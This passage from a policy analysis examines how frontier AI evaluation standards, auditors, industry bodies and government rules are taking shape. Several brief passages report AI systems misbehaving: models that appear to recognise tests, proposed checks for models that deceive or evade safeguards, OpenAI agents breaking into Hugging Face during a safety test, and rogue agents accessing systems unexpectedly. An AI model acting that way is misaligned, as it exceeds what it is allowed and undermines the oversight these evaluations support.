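The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to standardise these terms in AEF-1. The standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work and leaves the choice of questions and thresholds to others. The forum names three early examples of its use, all by evaluators. METR used AEF-1 for its *Frontier Risk Report*, Transluce for an evaluation about mental health, and SecureBio in its principles for working with companies.

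A developer that works with one of these evaluators may therefore follow parts of AEF-1 without adopting it as company policy. This could spread a standard effectively if good evaluators are scarce and all insist on the same terms. But a developer can also hire a less demanding evaluator, as the theory of forum shopping predicts.

Shortly before September 18, 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies. On that day, the forum published an open letter in response, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the leaders of several evaluation organisations. The signatories welcomed the calls but asked for five conditions.

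The signatories want evaluators to be independent and keep full editorial control. A developer could pay for an evaluation, but the payment could not depend on the result, and the evaluator could not do other significant business with the developer. They also want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, and to let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

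The letter's transparency condition goes further than many existing arrangements. Under it, evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings, describe the access they received, and speak directly to the company's board. Companies could request redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as privacy or public safety. An exit clause that let companies hide embarrassing findings would break this condition.

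The signatories also ask companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Finally, they want evaluators to have access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees, except where customers' data needs protection. They define equivalent access partly by comparison with senior employees who do similar risk assessments, which clarifies the companies' promise of employee-level access.

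The letter shows that many evaluators and academics agree on what good access would involve, but it doesn't commit any developer to providing it. The signatories signed as individuals, so their employers could still accept weaker terms, though that might embarrass an evaluation organization whose director had signed.

#### Who is qualified to evaluate?

AI evaluators have no common qualification. Under the letter, they should have deep technical expertise, but they don't have to pass an examination or have a minimum amount of experience. Anthropic's criteria are similar, and the company can apply them as it sees fit when choosing whom to work with.

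Readers often can't check whether an evaluator is suitable. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and the access they had. These omissions matter because *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some developers help to fund the organisations that evaluate their models. Most of the known money comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, so an evaluator may find it difficult to replace an unhappy developer's funding.

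### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues studied how companies respond to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

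The researchers then looked for findings that a company ought to take seriously. They found 211 that were based on evidence, concerned a particular model or developer, and might reveal a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk.

For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

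The true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86%, because a company might fix a problem quietly to avoid telling attackers about it, or fix it without mentioning who found it. But when fixes are quiet, the public can't tell a responsive company from one that ignores its evaluators. Casper has taken a public position on the subject by signing the letter on embedded evaluators, though the study's definitions are clear enough for others to repeat the count.

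Governments did little to make up for the lack of company responses. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The researchers recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for evaluators to check the results, like those regulators use for food, drugs and transport.

These results suggest that developers mostly treat outside evaluations as advice. An open standard might make that advice clearer and easier to compare without obliging developers to follow it.

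### When companies write their own tests

Abdu and Jacobs worry more about the authority that companies gain by designing their own evaluations than about the quality of those evaluations. People trust standards partly because experts and affected groups have negotiated them. When a company describes its own evaluations in the language of standards, it can gain some of that trust without the negotiation. It also starts to look like an expert on the subjects it tests, such as elections, child safety or bias.

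They argue that this moves authority away from regulators and specialists in those subjects and towards people who build AI. A political question, such as how much risk the public should bear, can then look like a technical one about the right score. Companies may also argue for delaying rules because testing is immature. Abdu and Jacobs cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and needed funding.

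Test questions have leaked, and some models show signs of recognizing tests, so Amodei's description was accurate. A law that relied on bad tests could do harm. But Abdu and Jacobs are right that the description puts AI companies in a strong position, because these companies employ many of the people who could improve the tests and decide when the tests are ready.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers outside evaluators advice on designing tests, and OpenAI hopes it will inform emerging standards. OpenAI has learned a good deal from working with evaluators, and it would be wasteful to ignore that experience. But if the playbook became the standard, OpenAI would have helped write the standard used to evaluate its own models.

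Traditional standards bodies have this problem too. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that critics have long accused industry of having too much influence over them, and that powerful companies have sometimes promoted complex standards to keep out competitors. A formal committee therefore isn't automatically more legitimate than a company, but it does let other people take part and object before it adopts a rule.

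The argument applies most strongly to thresholds. Nobody loses much political power when a developer writes free software for running tests, and biologists outside the companies wrote the VCT. But when Anthropic decides what counts as significant help towards a weapon, it also decides what risk other people will face. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety frameworks and other practices. This gives the public an outside opinion, but no developer has to change its threshold in response.

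### Why some standards have spread

The layers differ greatly in how much developers and evaluators already share.

| Layer | Most widely shared standard | Owner | Clearest known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Inspect | UK AISI | Evaluators use it for testing; developers use it for tools they publish |
| Test content | VCT | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Anthropic and OpenAI have used it to assess models for release |
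| Thresholds | None, but frameworks have a common form | Each developer | Each developer uses its own to decide releases |
| Procedure and access | AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators use it for their own work with companies |
| Auditors' qualifications | None | Developers and evaluators have separate criteria | Each developer uses its own to choose evaluators |

Cost seems to be the best explanation for Inspect's spread. Inspect is free, and the British government pays to maintain it, which solves the problem of finding a sponsor for an open standard. METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect fits this explanation, because an organisation with a few dozen evaluators would rather they spend their time on tests than on software. Quality also mattered, since Inspect had to be good enough for METR's long tasks.

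The VCT is more likely to have spread on merit. It covers practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory, and developers can compare a model's score with that of human experts. But cost also matters, since a developer that wanted an equivalent test would have to find and pay its own virologists.

The safety frameworks share a common form more because of imitation and endorsement than because of cost or merit. Three leading developers adopted METR's approach within about eight months, before anyone could have shown that it prevented harm. The approach was easy to copy because each company could set its own thresholds, and it spread widely partly because it left the hardest decisions to the companies.

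AEF-1 depends more on endorsement. It has well-known supporters and evaluators who use it, but its supporters still have to persuade developers to accept its terms even when an evaluation goes badly. METR's agreement with four companies suggests that a respected evaluator can sometimes persuade them.

Developers rarely explain why they chose one test or tool over another, so these explanations are tentative. Cost explains more of the adoption than endorsement does. Developers and evaluators have shared the tests and tools that are expensive to build and do not restrict what a company can sell.

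## Who is building a common standard, and who is staying out?

The largest developers already had an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, when they began to plan a common standard. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum, and its reports describe members' testing practices but leave the decisions to each member. In the summer of 2026, leaders from three of these companies called for institutions that could overrule a developer.

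### Three models for a regulator

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, June 2026) reported that he wanted a law requiring testing and auditing, as for cars, aircraft and drugs. Under his proposal, the government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

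Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and would use access to markets and frontier models to make them comply. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the three plans and found much agreement. All three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to take the lead.

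The American government had given them a reason to want settled rules. In June it froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

At the G7 summit that month, the companies also offered to share some of the work of oversight with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the G7 to accept, as long as the standards were enforceable and governments and civil society helped write them.

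### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published the most detailed plan on July 14, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A new standards body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model. Its developer would give the body access up to 30 days before release. The body would test the model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where the tests involved national security.

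Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the body had shown that its tests were effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The developer could still choose to withhold a model that passed, but its own framework could not override a failure. Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide whether the tests were effective and robust, or by what measure. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar objection and asked for a precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory testing.

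The proposal also deals with leaked and overused test questions. The body would update its evaluations perhaps every quarter and replace those that had become too easy. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later build private ones that developers had not seen.

Hassabis expected developers to want the "frontier" label for its prestige. That might attract some, especially newcomers that want customers to take them seriously. But a developer could earn the label by building a powerful model, without being particularly careful.

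Altman called the plan thoughtful, Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other AI companies, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

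### What FINRA can do that a club can't

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

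FINRA's power comes from the law. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to be a member, so expulsion can end its business. The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning by September.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
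| Who has to take part | Most firms that deal with the public | Nobody at first, then anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, restrictions and expulsion | No US release, once testing is mandatory | Not yet set out |
| Qualifications | Licenses securities professionals | Encourages outside auditors | Sets criteria for auditors |

Contracts could supply some of what the law gives FINRA if members promised several years of funding and access to their models, and agreed to penalties for breaking the rules. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, recommend tying money and access together so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one. They want the access to include models that a company uses only internally. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. But a contract binds only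 those who sign it, and a member that expected to fail a test could leave when its contract ended.

FINRA has also struggled to be strict, even with legal powers. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that a former head of enforcement thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy thought at least 13 deserved it. The consultancy advises people in securities disputes, so it may have set a low bar, but it is still surprising that FINRA labelled no firms at all.

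### How the government dropped out

For a few weeks, the government seemed likely to provide the missing powers. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that plan, the SEC would have overseen the new body. It has no obvious expertise in biological weapons, but it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator and supervise it.

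The plan then stalled. The fullest account is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by the American technology publication The Information. Officials had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed the idea. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which is compatible with outside lobbying. The White House's instruction resembles a suggestion that Japan's industry ministry made to Sony and JVC.

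Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before September 12, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate their testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two on an idea that had started with Hassabis's proposal. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

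The detailed accounts of SAFA date from that month. The White House accord of September 29, a set of voluntary commitments, may have changed what the companies need from a body of their own.

### What the Standards Authority would do

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also turn developers' existing voluntary promises into specific practices, as 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports. The disputed promise of employee-level access for evaluators, for example, needs to be made specific.

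Incident reporting probably has the strongest network effect of these functions. Each new member that reports its failures gives the others more to learn from, even if they disagree about how dangerous a model may be. Reporting became more urgent after a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and code, during a safety test. But a company that reports honestly may look worse than one that reports little, so the rules would have to define clearly what counts as an incident. OpenAI was already developing its own reporting framework in September and hoped it would inform federal rules. If SAFA also starts from that framework, the other members will have to adapt to a competitor's definitions.

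The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more of their own, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. CAISI was also in some disarray. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

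Membership was undecided too, but people familiar with the plan did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models. SAFA would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and its standards could apply to those developers later if their models became capable enough.

The working group had discussed candidates for senior posts, some of whom had not received a formal approach. The three companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist and White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Because METR evaluates these companies' models and Christiano has a formal tie to one of them, SAFA would need conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisers before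 it wrote any for auditors.

### Partners with different aims

OpenAI has been the most willing to proceed without the government. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, promised on September 9 to build voluntary standards "with or without government support". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane also called for mandatory federal requirements and described industry standards as a supplement. Altman was confident that the industry could police itself, and he and other executives said companies have incentives to limit AI's progress, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026).

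Amodei still prefers a regulator that can block releases from its first day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate in the meantime. The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. One developer's promise had quickly drawn another, which is how a bandwagon might start. But neither promise required much of the other company, and neither company had yet had to accept a result it disliked.

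Musk and Hassabis also backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the heads of the four biggest AI companies setting aside years of feuds within nine hours. Yet only three of those companies were in the working group, so agreeing on the need for caution had not led all four to build a standard together.

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe voluntary standards as a step towards a law, but if SAFA works well, legislators may feel less need to pass one. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The companies' motives are hard to know. Lehane asked Congress to act before the end of its session. A company that only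 wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do that, though a company can also ask for a law in the hope of shaping it.

### Why others object

*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) describes a report that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against such a body. Meta has reason for concern, since three of its competitors could choose the benchmarks that determine when its models need testing. In his best-known remarks, Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific, but someone could agree with him and still want a common test for cyberattacks. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that are talking about slowing down, so it would lose business if they did.

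Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails. He objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, telling critics that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies down. This only partly answers the charge, because a rule can slow the leaders and still be harder on a smaller competitor that is catching up.

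Open-weight developers worry that they will have little say in a standard written by companies with closed models, and that it will become a barrier to entry. Hassabis offered them seats on his board. Lehane wrote that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and pointed out that most open models compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier. These assurances help developers of weaker models, who would be exempt, more than they help a developer whose open model reaches the frontier. Hassabis's proposal would require that developer to help fix critical problems found after release, when people already have their own copies.

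Chinese developers are not reported to have taken part in the working group, but they might want an approval that American customers trust, for commercial reasons. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was nearly as good as the best American models, so it would probably have counted as a frontier model under Hassabis's plan. His rules would apply to foreign models too, but a voluntary body can't keep one out of the American market.

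President Xi Jinping has backed open-source AI and argued for global collaboration that no single country dominates, and China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. A Chinese company would find it politically awkward to join a body that three American companies founded on a plan that called for American leadership. Kahn suggests that a strict American standard could still spread abroad, much as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. But that precedent depends on a government agency with legal powers, and the standard would not cover models that a state builds for its own military.

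Other critics object to self-regulation in general. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI. Nguyen and colleagues compare a developer-funded body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to limit this problem by having more public than industry members on its board, but even public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

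They would separate three jobs that Hassabis gives to one body. Neutral funders would pay for writing the standards, the industry would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. This would prevent developers from using their money to influence the definition of "safe". It would also be slower to set up than a single body, and someone would have to find neutral funders. They also suggest certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's result on one day, since models change quickly.

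### JVC's methods, one by one

JVC recruited partners before it had a recorder to sell. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic likewise formed their working group before they had written a standard, so all three can still shape it. But JVC's first recruit, Hitachi, needed someone else's format, whereas each of the AI companies already has a working framework and could go back to it without losing much.

JVC also built machines for weaker partners. A standards body could similarly give smaller developers free tests, computing power and specialists' time. Hassabis's proposal comes close, because industry would fund large-scale testing, and a company with its first frontier model could presumably use the service without hiring its own virologists. Most smaller developers would be exempt, which would save them money but give them no reason to help the standard succeed.

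JVC's partners helped design VHS. SAFA looks weakest on this point, because the three companies were choosing its functions and discussing its leaders while Meta and Cohere were outside. If the group sets its benchmarks before inviting others, it will repeat Sony's mistake of tooling up the factory before showing prospective partners the machine. It could avoid this by admitting a few critics now, but agreement would then take longer, and the group might reasonably fear that a company opposed to any standard would join only to cause delay.

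VHS also needed partners with large capacity, which it found in Matsushita's factories and RCA's American sales network. In AI, the scarce resource is independent testing. The three leaders have plenty of specialists and computing power, but an evaluation that relies on their resources is less independent. METR and similar organisations are independent but small. CAISI could provide independent testing on a larger scale if the government gave it more money and steadier leadership. No buyer has yet chosen a standard that others then felt they had to follow, as RCA did.

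SAFA resembles the older U-Matic agreement more than it resembles VHS or Betamax. Sony, JVC and Matsushita shared the U-Matic standard for institutional recorders, then split over home recorders, where the market was much larger. AI developers could likewise share incident reports and common qualifications for auditors for years, then disagree over a threshold that would stop one of them from selling its best model.

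### Would the standard be open?

A standard's openness depends on who may read, use and change it. SAFA would probably publish its reporting rules and auditor criteria, because outsiders could not follow them otherwise, but it would have to keep many test questions secret.

Equal use of the standard depends on the membership rules. A developer might be free to follow the standard but need an approved auditor to call itself compliant, and the founders would have helped decide which auditors are approved. If non-members had to wait longer or pay more for an audit, they would not have equal use of the standard, even if its full text were public.

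SAFA could pass the control test as written without serving the test's purpose. No single user would control changes to the standard, but three competing users might control them together. Hassabis proposed a board with an independent majority. That would solve the problem if the independent members could change the standard over the companies' objections, but it would help much less if the companies could respond by cutting the budget.

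OpenAI also helped found a more open project, the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia plans to write modular, open specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can check. Companies could then reuse evidence about a model when they build products on it. The specifications would cover the whole supply chain, so they may be more useful to a bank buying an AI product than to a developer deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

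OpenAI takes part in at least eight other standards efforts, including the Frontier Model Forum and committees of the main international standards bodies. Following all of them is sensible for a large company, much as the retailer Sears sold both VHS and Beta recorders. If OpenAI, Google or Anthropic delayed a release because SAFA's assessors objected when its own assessors had not, that would be better evidence of commitment than membership.

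## Can governments, auditors and customers settle the choice?

A standard can prevail without a bandwagon if someone outside the industry makes the alternatives unattractive enough. Shops follow the card networks' security rules, whatever other shops do, because they need to take cards. Governments, courts, insurers and large customers could put AI developers in a similar position, and the White House has already agreed dates by which six companies should hire outside auditors. But hardly anyone with such power has yet told developers which tests to run or what score is too high.

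### Pressure without popularity

The bluntest method is to require developers by law to use a named standard. Lawmakers can also create a presumption of compliance, where the law sets a general duty, such as managing serious risks, and regulators presume that a developer has met it if it follows a particular standard. A developer that uses another method has to prove that it is good enough. Most developers will probably follow the named standard because that is easier, so its use spreads even though it isn't mandatory.

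A large customer can achieve much the same by contract. Since 2011 the US government has run FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud companies that want to sell to federal agencies. It uses published security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and outside assessors need accreditation to check them.

Auditors, insurers and courts influence the choice less directly. If a contract requires an audit without naming the criteria, auditors have to pick them, and the criteria that most auditors pick become the standard. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that skips a certain test. After an accident, a judge deciding whether a company was careful enough may look at what its competitors do.

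The earlier example of eleven organisations shows how strong such pressure can be. If all eleven use B, the worse standard, an organisation that switches to A alone loses 3. A sponsor of A would have to pay 3, 2 and 1 to the first three organisations to switch, or 6 in total, after which the rest would follow unpaid. A regulator could instead threaten to fine every user of B slightly more than 3. Each organisation would then switch regardless of what it expected the others to do, and once all had switched, nobody would pay the fine.

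The same power can do harm, because if all eleven were on A, a fine of slightly more than 7 would move them to B, where every one of them would be worse off. A regulator can move adopters without persuading them, but it still needs to know which standard is better, and with safety tests that is often unclear.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which SpaceX owns. Meta and Nvidia signed even though their chief executives had opposed the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning.

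The commitments were easy to accept. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they call for internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress, but that the White House announced no way to enforce them. The phrase "morally binding" was President Trump's. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would do.

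A government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of the next steps. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) said in October that the task force had told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their systems. On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed dates for some of the commitments.

| Date | What each company should do |
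|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In response to the year's incidents with rogue agents, the White House says the controls should ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). None of the dated commitments limits how much a model may help someone build a weapon.

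The order of the dates is also odd, because each company should hire its auditor a month before it needs the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, so two companies could both honour the accord while their auditors applied quite different rules.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Auditors might supply that standard if the companies don't. If two or three experienced evaluators win most of the work, they will probably reuse their checklists, and the six companies could end up with a largely common procedure that none of them chose. But each company picks its own auditor, so the checklist that spreads may not be the most demanding one.

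Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would begin using the framework. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. But if the design stays secret too, outsiders can't criticise it and other countries can't adopt it, so the framework can't serve as an open standard even if the tests are excellent.

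### California and its imitators

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law doesn't specify a test or set a threshold for dangerous abilities.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, explains the law's approach. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. Legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

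This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it protects the developers' own standards. OpenAI and Anthropic can both comply while setting different thresholds for biological weapons. The law may make a shared threshold less urgent, because each company's framework now has a legal function.

A coalition could still use SB 53 to its advantage. Each framework must describe how the developer approaches national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If several developers agreed on a common test procedure, every company covered by the law would have to consider it publicly. A company could decline to use it, but would probably have to explain why to journalists and perhaps to a court.

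Much depends on how strictly California applies the law. Ziosi and colleagues list several open choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for comparing frameworks. Readers will learn little if officials accept a general promise to test for biological risk. Officials could make frameworks comparable without setting a threshold themselves if they expected companies to report the test, the score and the reasoning.

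New York and Illinois have adopted approaches similar to California's, so the form of California's law is spreading among states, much as the form of the developers' policies spread among companies. Both the laws and the policies leave the hardest numbers to the developers.

### Europe's presumption

The European Union has gone further in naming a text. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act doesn't list any such tools, but developers can rely on a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that don't sign the code must show the European Commission that they comply in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

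Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission and took comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers. Anyone can read the code and no single developer controls it, so it is closer to an open standard than any company's framework. Under the code, developers should also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available.

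But the code again leaves the threshold itself to developers. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk, explains why it considers a given level acceptable, and decides whether to proceed. The Commission can challenge a poor explanation, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine these developers. Developers therefore still write their own frameworks in Europe, though with less freedom than in California.

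The Act provides for a stronger mechanism later, the harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and which is cited in the EU's official journal. A developer that follows such a standard is formally presumed to comply with whatever duties it covers. A harmonised threshold could displace Anthropic's or Google's own without relying on developers to adopt it because others have.

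| Measure | Binding? | Who sets the threshold for danger? | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Each developer | None specified |
| US testing framework | No | Not public | None known |
| SB 53 | Yes | Each developer, in a published framework | Fines |
| EU AI Act and code | The Act is; the code is optional | Each developer, with reasons the Commission can challenge | Must prove compliance another way; possible fines |

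### Experts without powers

Governments could also settle the choice by running a testing centre so good that everyone accepts its judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute currently has the stronger claim to this. In October it offered, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal technical standards. It thinks existing practices have fallen behind because risks are now emerging during development, before a model is finished. It wrote that it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

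The offer is modest because the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe how fragile its access is. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute put more effort into its software, Inspect. Several other national institutes already use it, and it could become the standard for auditing firms and developers as well.

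That is probably the institute's best chance of setting a lasting standard, because Inspect spreads without access to unreleased models. Such a standard would not settle what counts as dangerous. In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) argued that government, accountable to Parliament, should make such decisions. Britain has no frontier AI safety law, and the committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of risk thresholds, of independent checks on developers' safety claims and of any power to halt a release. It also observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's.

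The American centre's government has far more leverage over the leading developers, most of which are American. Yet ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. British officials still list it among the technical authorities they work with, under the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It may do excellent work in private, but a standard-setter needs outsiders to trust its reasoning, which they can't assess unless it is published.

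### Are formal standards bodies fast enough?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says it usually takes about three years to develop a standard. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy in less time. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards supporting the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

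Test questions need updating more often than auditors' qualifications do. Good questions can leak or become too easy within months, so a committee that takes three years to approve them would approve outdated ones. ISO/IEC 17025, the existing ISO standard for testing laboratories, sets out how a competent laboratory should work and leaves the choice of tests to others. AI evaluators could follow the same division, with a formal body accrediting them and a faster group updating the tests.

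Mueller and Yoo argue persuasively that private consensus standards can be developed quickly, but their case relies partly on companies' fear of worse public rules. Duball reports that President Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, so companies have less to fear from Washington. The states and the European Union can still impose rules on developers, but a company that expects no federal law has less reason to write a demanding standard of its own.

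### Buyers, insurers and judges

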